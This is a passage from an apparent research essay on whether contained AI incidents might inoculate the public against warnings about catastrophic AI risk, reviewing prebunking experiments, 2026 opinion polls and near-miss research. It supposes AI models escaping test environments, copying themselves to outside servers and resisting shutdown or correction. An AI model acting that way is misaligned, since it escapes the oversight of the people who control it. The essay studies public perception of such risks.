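Researchers also know little about where the upper limit lies, because their messages have seldom created more than moderate threat. Compton reports that a stronger forewarning in one study created no more threat than the usual kind. The limits probably vary between people too. A security engineer might find an AI's escape unremarkable, while someone who had never imagined that software could escape might be shocked. Experimenters can test a message beforehand and adjust it, but nobody can do this with a real incident. The same event could inoculate some people, alarm others and leave the rest indifferent, and researchers who reported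 only the average might find no effect.

### Hearing a bad argument first

A poor argument for AI risk might make people resistant even without an incident. Writers on LessWrong, an online forum associated with the rationalist community, informally use the term "idea inoculation" for cases in which someone hears a bad version of an idea, rejects it, and then dismisses a better version because it sounds familiar. Unlike in McGuire's procedure, where the experimenter supplies the refutation, the listener has to find the flaw, or at least believe there is one.

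Tormala and Petty's experiments only partly support this idea. Students who resisted a message they thought was weak resisted new arguments no better than the control group did. This suggests that an obviously silly argument for AI catastrophe would do little to help people resist a good one. But the effect depended on how strong students thought the message was, and people can mistake a poor argument for the best one available. In later experiments, students became more certain of their views after resisting a message from an expert, but not after resisting the same message from someone with little expertise. The effect also appeared mainly among people who thought carefully about the message.

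Suppose a famous scientist says on television that AI will destroy humanity because it will come to hate us. A viewer replies that software doesn't hate anyone, and concludes that even the experts have no good case. Later the viewer hears a different argument, that a very capable system could cause a catastrophe while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with hatred. The earlier reply doesn't answer this argument, but rejecting the first one may have made the viewer confident enough to resist it anyway. Rejecting the same claim from an anonymous commenter would probably have given the viewer less confidence.

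A bad argument could do some harm even if nobody mistakes it for a strong one. In Papageorgis and McGuire's study, students who had seen some objections refuted also found other objections less credible. A listener who thinks "I've heard this before" may also stop paying attention before reaching the new part.

An experiment could test whether people resist warnings about AI out of inattention or certainty. Researchers could have people reject a poor argument for AI risk, then give them a better one, telling half of them at the start exactly how it differs from the first. If people dismissed the better argument because it sounded familiar, this explanation should make them more open to it. If they had become more certain that AI is under control, they should still resist the argument despite the explanation.

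## How far prebunking spreads and how long it lasts

Each of McGuire's messages defended a single belief. Most recent work on inoculation is about misinformation. Psychologists call the treatment prebunking because people get the warning and the refutation before they meet the false claim, whereas debunking corrects a claim they have already heard. Some prebunking messages answer one claim, such as the claim that scientists disagree about the cause of global warming. Others teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating, that a writer could use on any subject.

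Learning about manipulation techniques could make people resist more arguments than hearing a single argument refuted, as when a company reassures the public after an AI incident. Someone who concluded from an incident that alarming stories about AI are usually manipulative might resist arguments that nobody has made yet. That person might have become a better judge of arguments, or might just be harder to convince. Prebunking researchers have been debating since 2023 which of these effects their treatments have.

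### Teaching people to spot techniques

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five roughly 90-second videos, each about one technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. Viewers got a warning about misleading content, an explanation of the technique and harmless examples, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers kept politics out so that viewers would not feel their own side was under attack.

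In six experiments, almost 6,500 participants watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten made-up social media posts. For each post, they saw at random either a version that used the technique or a neutral version with similar content. The manipulative versions were not necessarily false.

In the first five experiments, the inoculation videos made people better at recognising posts that used the technique, by between 0.28 standard deviations (for scapegoating) and 0.68 (for false dichotomies). They had smaller effects on which posts people trusted or wanted to share, ranging from 0.10 to 0.32, and three of those ten effects were not statistically significant.

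Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, the researchers showed some of these viewers a headline and asked which manipulation technique it contained. They collected 22,632 answers, about half of them from similar users who had not seen a video. Viewers did better, but the standardised difference was 0.09, just under the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. If 50% of non-viewers had answered correctly, this difference would mean that about 54.5% of viewers did. Every headline contained a technique, so the test could not show whether viewers had also started to see manipulation in headlines that had none.

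People may also recognise a technique when asked about it in a survey but miss it while scrolling. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) raised this problem in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, and found only a limited benefit when they tested inoculation in a feed.

Some critics doubt that any of this is still inoculation. People who watch a video about false dichotomies may have no opinion on the posts they later rate, in which case there is no belief to protect and no D to calculate. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford recalls hearing someone describe inoculation theory as a way for psychologists to rebrand media literacy. According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, inoculation differs from media literacy because its messages create enough threat to trigger resistance. The YouTube videos open with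 a warning, so they may meet this condition. *An Analysis of Studies Testing Digital Interventions to Inoculate Against Misinformation*, a 2026 systematic review by Loughnan and colleagues, describes such games and videos as novel applications of several recent extensions of the theory.

For AI, what the researchers measured matters more than the name. Someone could become good at spotting false dichotomies and still be persuaded by a careful argument that doesn't contain one.

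Chun, Durbin and colleagues came closer to McGuire's test in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*. They gave half of 3,007 Americans a message about "fake experts", people who pose as authorities on subjects they know little about. The message explained how the tobacco industry had used fake experts to dispute the risks of smoking, and included short passages on climate change and genetically modified food. All participants later read a misleading article about one of those two subjects.

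People who had read the message were less inclined to click on headlines that quoted unreliable experts, but no more inclined to click on reliable ones. The message also directly made their beliefs about climate change more accurate, but Chun and colleagues found no evidence that it worked as an inoculation by reducing the damage done by the misleading articles.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

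People can catch more manipulation either by getting better at telling manipulative messages from sound ones or by calling more messages manipulative regardless of quality. Researchers can measure these separately using signal detection theory.

Let H be the share of manipulative messages that a person calls manipulative, and F the share of sound messages that the person wrongly calls manipulative. Then:

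d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, or d′, which misinformation researchers usually call discrimination, measures how well someone tells manipulative messages from sound ones. Response bias, or c, measures whether someone tends to call messages manipulative or sound. It is 0 if they make both kinds of error at the same rate, and negative if they lean towards calling messages manipulative.

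The table compares two imaginary treatments, one that improves discrimination and one that only makes people more suspicious.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | .69 | .31 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Better discrimination | .77 | .23 | 1.48 | 0.00 |
| More suspicion | .84 | .50 | 0.99 | −0.50 |

Suppose someone judges 100 manipulative messages and 100 sound ones. If they get better at telling the two apart, they catch 8 more manipulative messages and wrongly reject 8 fewer sound ones. If they instead become more suspicious, they catch 15 more manipulative messages but also wrongly reject 19 more sound ones. A researcher who asked only about the manipulative messages would conclude that suspicion was the better treatment.

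Suspicion causes even more mistakes in everyday life because most people come across more true news than false, as Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) point out in *Re-examining the bad news game*. If nine messages in ten are true, someone who judges 1,000 of them will make 310 mistakes before treatment, 230 if treatment makes them better at telling true from false, and 466 if it makes them more suspicious.

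### Three analyses that disagree

In the online game Bad News, players pose as producers of fake news and win followers by using six manipulation techniques. More than a million people have played it. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game. The original researchers had mostly compared average ratings of news items, which mix the ability to tell true from false with a general tendency to judge items true or false. When the reanalysis separated the two, and the true and false items were comparable, players had become more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true items from false ones.

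Researchers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same answers. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, reported that 15 minutes of play made people more resistant to misinformation that had gone viral. Seabrooke and colleagues list a reanalysis of its first experiment, which had 1,216 participants. The reanalysis found a negligible gain in discrimination, 0.02 standard deviations, and a shift towards suspicion of 0.37 standard deviations.

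Supporters of prebunking replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical of news in general.

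*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments with 30,530 people, reached a different result. It compared several treatments using each participant's own data. Inoculation changed people's ability to tell true news from false by only 0.002 (95% interval −0.127 to 0.144) and made them slightly more likely to judge news false (0.104, interval 0.008 to 0.212). Paying people for correct answers improved their ability by 0.199 without making them more suspicious, so some of them could evidently judge news better than they usually bothered to.

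The conflict arises partly because the teams included different experiments. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked only at games, but Simchon and colleagues report that games improved discrimination too, so the choice of experiments can't fully explain the conflict. The preprint's estimates for inoculation come from a main analysis in which only 729 of 19,260 people were inoculated. The interval is wide enough to allow a modest gain, so the preprint contradicts Simchon and colleagues less than it first seems to.

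The choice of news items also affects what a study can measure. In the first large study of Bad News, players rated only two true headlines, both so widely covered that their ratings were close to the top of the scale before anyone played. Those ratings had little room to rise, so the study could not accurately measure any change in how well players told true headlines from false ones.

An Indian study found an unusually large improvement of 0.45, but every participant saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for about half. The chance of a participant rating a true headline above a false one was about 73% before the game and 72% after it. The sample was too small to rule out a slight gain, but a gain as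 large as the original should have been visible.

Stafford notes that the 33 experiments all came from the supporters' own research group, so they could share a flaw. If the false items had obvious but unrealistic signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot those signs without getting any better at judging real news. More experiments of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Stafford also cites an independent study from 2024 in which people became more sceptical but no better at telling true items from false ones. Even so, the larger analysis made Stafford more inclined to believe that prebunking works.

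An earlier meta-analysis seems to support the optimists. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 42,530 people. Inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in real information by 0.20, whereas general suspicion would have lowered both.

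But Loughnan and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, argue that at least 11 of the studies behind the result for real information, which carry 41% of its weight, measured something else. The journal has since published a corrected version of the meta-analysis, and the figures above come from it. It still combines 26 studies for that result, so it seems to have kept the disputed ones.

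Prebunking can sometimes help people recognise false statements without making them worse at judging true ones. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports an exploratory analysis in which people who received a treatment focused on accuracy became slightly better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action, and judged true statements about as well as before.

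These results suggest that prebunking slightly improves people's ability to tell misleading content from reliable content when the test resembles the lesson, and that some games also make people more suspicious. The size of either effect with realistic material remains unclear.

### How protection fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 people in total, on how long these effects last. The experiments tested a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the Bad News game and the video on emotional language. After about nine days, some participants also received a booster, which repeated the treatment or reminded them of it.

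The table shows how much treated people differed from untreated people, in standard deviations. Each row uses a different outcome, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Treatment | Immediately | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text's effect had roughly halved to 0.38 after eight days, and then declined more slowly. The game's effect had fallen to 0.24 after nine days and was no longer statistically significant, though with only 674 people, the experiment may have been too small to detect what remained. The video kept about 78% of its effect for the full 29 days. But Maertens and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that video effects lost significance within two weeks, so a month may be an optimistic estimate of how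 long they last.

They found no sign of the early growth in protection that McGuire had predicted. The text was a weak test of this idea, because it had refuted the same claim that people then faced, and McGuire expected a delay to help mainly against new arguments.

Of the three treatments, the text most resembles a company's reassurance, because it defended a particular belief that people then saw attacked. Participants first estimated what percentage of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change. After reading a misleading petition, untreated people lowered their average estimate from 84.3% to 79.5%. People who read the inoculation text just before the petition raised theirs from 84.7% to 92.1%.

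The gap at the end, which looks like very strong protection, combines the direct effect of the text with any resistance to the petition, because the text also told people about the scientific consensus and the researchers took the first measurement before anyone read it. Chun and colleagues used a similar petition in a design that could separate the two, and detected only the direct effect. The text experiment is good evidence that a message can influence belief for a month, but weaker evidence that resistance lasts that long.

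Boosters helped in some cases. People who read the text twice showed a larger effect at 29 days than people who read it once, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the video, a reminder of how emotional language works produced an effect of 0.44 at 29 days. A booster that only repeated the warning about misinformation produced an effect of 0.26, little better than the 0.23 without a booster. This fits the finding by Maertens and colleagues that memory of the treatment predicted lasting effects better than motivation did. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden report that effects have lasted up to 13 weeks with regular reminders or boosters.

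### Sound arguments that look manipulative

If prebunking only helped people tell sound messages from bad ones, it should not weaken a sound argument about catastrophic AI risk. In the worked example, the share of sound messages people reject falls from .31 to .23. If prebunking instead made people more suspicious in general, that share would rise to half, and people would reject more sound arguments about AI as well as more bad ones.

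In the video experiments, though, a "manipulative" post was one that used a certain technique, and a sound argument can use the same technique. "Either we stop building these systems or everyone dies" looks like a false dichotomy, even if the speaker has good reasons to think there are only two outcomes. It is also hard to describe human extinction without frightening people. A viewer who had learned the lesson well might accept a sober version of an argument and dismiss a frightening one. So even a treatment that raised d′ could make people resist a sound warning if it used a technique they had learned to spot.

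In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by teaching people about 13 groups of persuasion strategies and reminding them that using such a strategy does not make a claim false. In an experiment with 749 American adults, the lesson did not significantly improve judgement overall, but with unfamiliar claims it widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. It barely changed belief in true claims. Many people will find arguments about catastrophic AI risk unfamiliar, so a similar lesson might help them judge those arguments without making them dismiss the sound ones.

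The public rarely gets such a lesson after an AI incident. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that Bad News fails to improve discrimination partly because players practise spotting fake news and learn little about recognising true news. News coverage of AI scares that turned out to be exaggerated may have the same weakness. A reader who sees five such stories learns that warnings about AI can be wrong, but not what a well-founded warning looks like. This seems more likely to make the reader suspicious than discerning. However, none of these experiments tested that directly, and they used short posts and headlines, which give people much less to judge than a full argument about AI would.

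### Whether new incidents could act as boosters

Protection that fades within weeks will make little difference to someone who hears a serious argument about catastrophic risk two years after an incident. It could matter more in the short term, for example if legislators hold a hearing within two weeks and a witness argues that more capable systems could permanently escape human control.

New incidents might renew the protection. If a company contains another escape and explains how, that may remind people of the earlier explanation, and the video experiment suggests that reminders of content work better than repeated warnings. But the boosters in these experiments contained no bad news. A second escape would come with another reassurance, but also with evidence that the first repair had not solved the general problem, so people who remembered the first reassurance might trust the second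 one less.

New incidents would also stop working as boosters if they became so routine that journalists no longer reported the explanation.

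## Whether people hold a belief in AI safety that could be protected

A small AI incident can inoculate people only if they already believe that advanced AI is under control and will stay that way. Polls from the first half of 2026 suggest that few Americans were sure of this, although pollsters seldom asked about control directly.

### American opinion before July 2026

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March. In it, 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next ten years, and 42% expected a negative one.

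This question covers all of AI's possible effects, including those on jobs, and 41% of employed respondents were worried about losing work or hours to it. An accountant might expect AI to harm the country because it will do exactly what employers tell it to. That accountant is pessimistic about AI but doesn't doubt that people control it, so we can't assume that the 42% reject the protected belief.

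The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closer to measuring that belief. The institute, which favours stronger regulation of AI, polled 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June. It asked whether they agreed that people run a serious risk of losing control of AI as it advances, and that Congress should make sure someone deals with this risk. The table compares the answers with those to two broader questions.

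| Question | Month (2026) | Confident | Worried | In between or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What impact will AI have on the US over the next 10 years? | February–March | 17% positive | 42% negative | 32% equally positive and negative |
| Are you more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about the risks? | June | 18% excited | 56% concerned | 25% neutral or not sure |
| Is loss of control a serious risk that Congress should address? | June | 7% disagree | 84% agree | 9% not sure |

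The 84% probably overstates how many people doubt that AI will stay under control. The statement combines a claim about risk with a demand for action, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Someone could also think the risk is serious and still expect developers to manage it. But even if the true figure were much lower, belief in control would be far from a truism like the one about toothbrushing, for which about three quarters of McGuire's students marked the top of the scale.

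Many of these voters may hold a weaker belief, that people can keep AI under control if governments set the right rules. When the AI Policy Institute made them choose, 66% preferred mandatory safety standards and 21% preferred a ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe. 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, though the question didn't specify how it would work. People who want an off switch presumably assume that engineers can build one, and few may have heard the argument that a very capable system could stop anyone from switching it off. If so, "we could always switch it off" may be closer to one of McGuire's truisms than "AI is under control today", but the poll didn't ask whether people believed they could always switch AI off.

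### How a truism stops being one

A belief can lose the near-universal support that McGuire's experiments relied on. When Fransen and colleagues had 56 students rate his original truisms on the 15-point scale, the averages ranged from 6.25 to 11.73, all below the required 13. Scores of 7 to 9 mean "uncertain", so on average the students leaned slightly towards rejecting at least one statement that McGuire's students had taken for granted.

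In the main study, 188 students scored below 10 on one or both of the truisms, about 18% of those who properly completed the first session. Fransen and colleagues suggest that people now encounter so much conflicting information that fewer beliefs go unquestioned. They give the example of childhood vaccination, which was normal for years, so many parents never learned the reasons for it and were poorly prepared when they heard arguments against it.

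The belief that people will keep control of AI was probably never that secure, because films and novels have shown people losing control of it for decades. This limits how much inoculation could protect the belief. Suppose a strong argument would lower someone's belief from 12 to 8 on McGuire's scale. A perfect defence would prevent that 4-point drop. Someone who starts at 3 can drop only 2 points before reaching the bottom of the scale, so a defence could prevent a drop of at most 2 points.

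People's initial beliefs about AI also vary more than beliefs about toothbrushing did. Fransen and colleagues warn that such variation makes a true inoculation effect harder to detect, especially when researchers measure opinion only once.

### Concern without a developed argument

People can tell a pollster that AI worries them without having thought much about why. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, which the polling company sponsored itself. Support for regulation was high, with 89% wanting independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release. But 35% were not sure who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety. And 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge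 if a model was safe.

Answering these questions takes more knowledge than judging whether loss of control is serious, so we would expect more people to be unsure. Still, the gap between 56% and the 9% who were unsure about loss of control suggests that some of the agreement reflects general unease. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 78% of people had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but they could have heard about data centres and chatbots without hearing an argument about control.

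These opinions do not yet follow party lines either. The AI Policy Institute found that 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed with the statement about loss of control. This could make these opinions easier to change than opinions on issues where people follow their party.

Two people may both tell a pollster that they are concerned about AI, though one has read why a system more capable than its developers might resist correction and the other has seen some alarming headlines. If a company explains how it contained an escaped model, the first person will notice that the explanation doesn't cover more capable systems. The second person, who doesn't have that objection, may feel reassured. Only if reassured would the second person have a belief in AI safety that inoculation could protect.

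### Treating people who already doubt

Therapeutic inoculation means changing people's minds and then protecting their new view. Compton (2020), in *Prophylactic Versus Therapeutic Inoculation Treatments for Resistance to Influence*, calls it one of the most significant departures from the original theory. To demonstrate it, a study has to show that the message changed people's views and that the change then survived an attack better than it otherwise would have.

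*Beyond Simple Inoculation* (Ivanov, Rains and colleagues, 2017) compared inoculation messages with supportive messages in a three-phase experiment with 282 people. Inoculation messages moved people with neutral or opposing attitudes towards the position in the message, and helped them keep their new attitudes when that position was later attacked. Supportive messages did the same, but less well. This is the most direct evidence that inoculation could work on people who doubt that AI is under control.

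Inoculation may not work on them the way McGuire described, though. When the researchers reanalyzed the same experiment, they found that inoculation had increased threat and counterarguing among people who already agreed with the message, but not among those who were neutral or opposed. This makes sense, because you can hardly warn people that their belief is open to attack if they don't hold it. Compton, Ivanov and Hester (2022), in *New Directions for Inoculation Theory and Affect Research*, also expect people who disagree with a message to have different emotional responses to it. A worried reader, for example, would take "we contained it" as an attack on their own view.

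#### Climate change

Other studies often cited as evidence for therapeutic inoculation provide less clear evidence of resistance. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) asked 2,167 Americans to estimate what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants then read one or more messages and estimated again. One message gave the correct figure, 97%, and another was a petition claiming that over 31,000 scientists disagreed. Some people also read a brief inoculation, which warned about misleading tactics and repeated that scientists agree. A detailed version added facts about the petition, including that Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls were among its signatories.

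| What people read | Change in estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Neither message (a word puzzle) | +0.4 |
| The 97% figure | +19.7 |
| The petition | −9.0 |
| The 97% figure, then the petition | −0.5 |
| The 97% figure and brief inoculation, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The 97% figure and detailed inoculation, then the petition | +12.7 |

The petition eliminated the benefit of the 97% figure, and the detailed inoculation preserved about two thirds of it. The brief inoculation helped Republicans as well as Democrats. Republicans who read the 97% figure and then the petition lowered their estimates by 8.0 points, while those who also read the brief inoculation raised theirs by 6.9 points. These figures are imprecise because the six groups included only 390 Republicans in total.

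van der Linden and colleagues did not measure beliefs between the inoculation and the petition, so, like the later text experiment by Maertens and colleagues, theirs can't separate resistance from the direct effect of the messages. Nor were most participants really opposed to the message, since their average first estimate was already above 70%.

Later work on climate change has been less encouraging. In the 12-country study of climate disinformation, six inoculation strategies had no significant effect on people's beliefs about climate change.

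#### Elections

An experiment on election rumours shows the difference between protecting people who reject a claim and persuading people who accept it. For *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 US election. Each person rated, from 0 to 10, their confidence in one of five false rumours, such as that widespread voter fraud had occurred. Half then read an AI-written article refuting the rumour, and half read about remote work. Everyone then read a persuasive article supporting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing website Breitbart, and rated their confidence again.

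Belief in the rumours rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who did not receive the refutation, and fell slightly from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who did. Democrats mostly rejected the rumours at the start. Their belief rose by 0.70 points without the refutation and by 0.15 with it, which looks like ordinary inoculation.

Republicans' belief in the rumour began at about 7.3, so many of them already believed it. The refutation worked on them too, and Linegar and colleagues report that firm believers contributed to the overall result, for example by moving from 10 to 8. The effect was therefore mainly persuasion. People kept the new view after one article, but that article had raised untreated Republicans' belief by only 0.25 points, so there was little to resist.

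A week later, treated people still believed the rumour less, but the refutation no longer had a significant effect on their confidence that officials would count votes accurately across the country. Linegar and colleagues suggest that facts may be enough to rebut a particular rumour but not a more ingrained scepticism. Similarly, a company might convince worried people that one incident was harmless without lastingly changing their views on the control of AI.

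#### Vaccination

*Inoculation theory in the post‐truth era*, a review by Compton, van der Linden and colleagues (2021), describes experiments on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical cancer. Young women who already favoured the vaccine read an inoculation message, then an attack on the vaccine a week later. They ended with more positive attitudes than untreated women, and messages defending vaccines in general worked as well as messages defending the HPV vaccine. Because these women already had a belief to protect, the result isn't evidence about people who distrust vaccines. It suggests that defending a broad belief can protect a narrower one. For a company's reassurance about a single model to protect a belief in AI safety generally, protection would have to spread the other way.

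*Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* tested messages about COVID-19 vaccines in a place where people had little trust in the government. People who read inoculation messages had more favourable attitudes than those who read supportive messages, but differed little from the control group. Inoculation may have seemed effective only because the supportive messages put people off. Many Americans also distrust the AI industry. In the Verasight survey, 43% thought that AI companies had designed their proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% mainly to protect the public. A company that responds to an incident only by praising its own safety record might make such people more sceptical.

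### Who might still believe that AI is under control

Even if the public as a whole has too little confidence in AI's safety to protect, some groups, perhaps young people, may still have enough. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 26% of voters under 35 were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 12% of those aged 65 and over. But 77% of voters under 35 also agreed that loss of control was a serious risk that Congress should address, so excitement about AI does not seem to require confidence in its safety.

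The Annenberg Public Policy Center similarly found that, among the 7% of Americans who expected AI's impact to be very positive, more than two fifths thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. This group contains fewer than 100 respondents, but they are the people we would most expect to be satisfied with existing safeguards.

Using AI does not guarantee optimism either. Two thirds of people in the same survey had used it at least a few times in the past month. Even if everyone who expected a positive impact was among them, they would be only about a quarter of users. People who rely on AI for hours a day may be more confident, but the survey did not report their views separately.

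People who trust AI companies are better candidates for holding a belief in AI safety. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a nationally representative US survey from 2023 that people with more trust in AI companies and AI technologies were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. Some of them presumably believe that developers have their systems under control, though others may trust companies to make useful products or dislike regulation.

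The best evidence on officials is older and covers only local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected them to be negative. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 22% expected positive effects and 55% expected negative ones.

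These officials were no more confident than the public, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they may depend heavily on whoever explains an incident to them. State and federal officials, who have more power over AI companies, could have quite different views, and so could officials in 2026.

None of these surveys sampled investors or AI engineers. We can't infer their beliefs from their work, because someone may invest in an AI company while thinking its products are dangerous, and an engineer may join one to make its products safer. Engineers who believe that AI is under control may also have heard the main objections and worked out replies. Their belief would then be unlike McGuire's truisms, and one more contained incident might add little to their defences.

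## How people interpret an incident that was contained

Inoculation researchers write their own messages, but nobody prepares an AI incident for its audience. If a model escapes from a test environment and engineers shut it down, everyone who hears about it has to decide for themselves what it shows.

An incident also gives people new evidence, which a refuted objection usually doesn't. Even after an escape has been fully explained, people still know that a model got out and that engineers stopped it. They could reasonably conclude that AI is more dangerous than they thought, or less, without anyone trying to persuade them.

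One experiment used an event as the strong attack that inoculation is meant to protect against. Decision Research's *Risk Communication* describes four surveys of a national panel. A randomly chosen group read an inoculating message about risk, and later everyone read a scenario in which a bomb explodes on an airliner. Confidence in the US agencies responsible for homeland and transport security fell less among people who had read the message. The researchers subtracted confidence before the scenario from confidence after it. If "before" means the first survey, which preceded the message, the result mixes resistance to the event with any direct boost from the message. Either way, the experiment tested whether a message can soften the effect of an event, while the AI hypothesis is that an event can soften the effect of a later argument.

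### What people learn from a near miss

Research on near misses is a better guide to how people interpret an event that ends well. In *Close encounters*, the risk researcher Robin Dillon defines a near miss as an event in which someone has real reason to expect a disaster but escapes it by chance, as when a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city. A contained AI escape fits this definition only if luck helped prevent a disaster. If a safeguard worked as its designers intended, the good outcome is better evidence of how well the safeguard works.

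Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, proposed that past near misses help explain why people are so often unprepared for familiar hazards such as hurricanes. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) had already reported two experiments on this in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. In the first, people who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to say they would buy flood insurance. In the second, which varied the stated probability of hurricane damage, people with near-miss information were less willing to evacuate.

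Even specialists in risk and natural disasters chose less insurance after a near miss, and some participants chose none, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. Managers seem to make a similar mistake. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations learn little from near misses because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. An AI engineer who has seen several models escape and cause no harm might become less cautious for the same reason.

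Near misses seem to change how dangerous a situation feels more than how likely people think a disaster is. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a later experiment on hurricanes, in which a harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general. This optimism helped explain why they took fewer precautions, while their willingness to take risks stayed the same. Dillon believes that people remember the good outcome, and that this memory makes the next hazard feel less threatening even when they know the statistics.

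The effect depends on what people think the near miss showed. Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if people conclude that the system withstood the danger, and "vulnerable" if they conclude that a disaster almost happened. People can often interpret the same event either way. Suppose an AI model copies itself to an outside server and a monitoring program flags the copy an hour later. Someone could conclude that the monitoring works, or that the model had an hour to act undetected.

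Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, report that people who take the resilient reading underestimate later dangers and make riskier decisions, while the vulnerable reading counters this effect and encourages precautions. But the vulnerable reading may do no more than cancel the effect. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) summarises the team's research as showing that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people who hear about no near miss. The 2015 experiment fits this summary, because people who heard about a harmless near miss protected themselves less than either group. If AI incidents work the same way, campaigners who persuade the public that an escape was a close call might prevent complacency without increasing concern.

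Sandman makes an exception for near misses that are vivid and frightening, such as Three Mile Island, a contained nuclear accident that caused lasting alarm. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma describe a study of another exception, a Florida county that Hurricane Andrew narrowly missed in 1992. Homes in the county's flood zones lost 19% of their value compared with homes elsewhere in the county. Andrew had devastated another part of the state, so buyers could see what a direct hit would have done. An AI escape might similarly cause more alarm if a comparable system had recently done serious damage somewhere else.

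Most of the experiments used hypothetical decisions, but *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) studied a real threat. The researchers interviewed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida by telephone over five days in 2019, while forecasters expected the storm to hit. Dorian never made landfall in the state. Several months later, 255 of the same people answered a second survey. They were less worried about flooding than they had been during the threat, but we would expect that once any danger has passed. Without a measurement from before the storm, we can't tell whether the near miss left people less worried than they would have been if Dorian had never formed.

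The effect is not universal either. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that near-losses changed how much insurance people bought and sold when the outcome depended on what others did, but not how individuals valued it on their own. People may therefore respond partly to how they expect others to react. This could matter for AI, because most people hear about incidents along with other people's opinions of them. Dillon notes that researchers don't yet know which interpretation prevails when people who found a near miss reassuring discuss it with people who took it as a warning.

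### How a near miss differs from inoculation

A near miss and an inoculation message can both leave people calm when a later warning comes. But a near miss makes people feel safer immediately, without anyone having refuted anything. A homeowner who skips flood insurance because the last storm missed the house hasn't learned a reply to the case for insurance. An inoculated person would have a reply, but might feel no safer than anyone else until they heard the argument.

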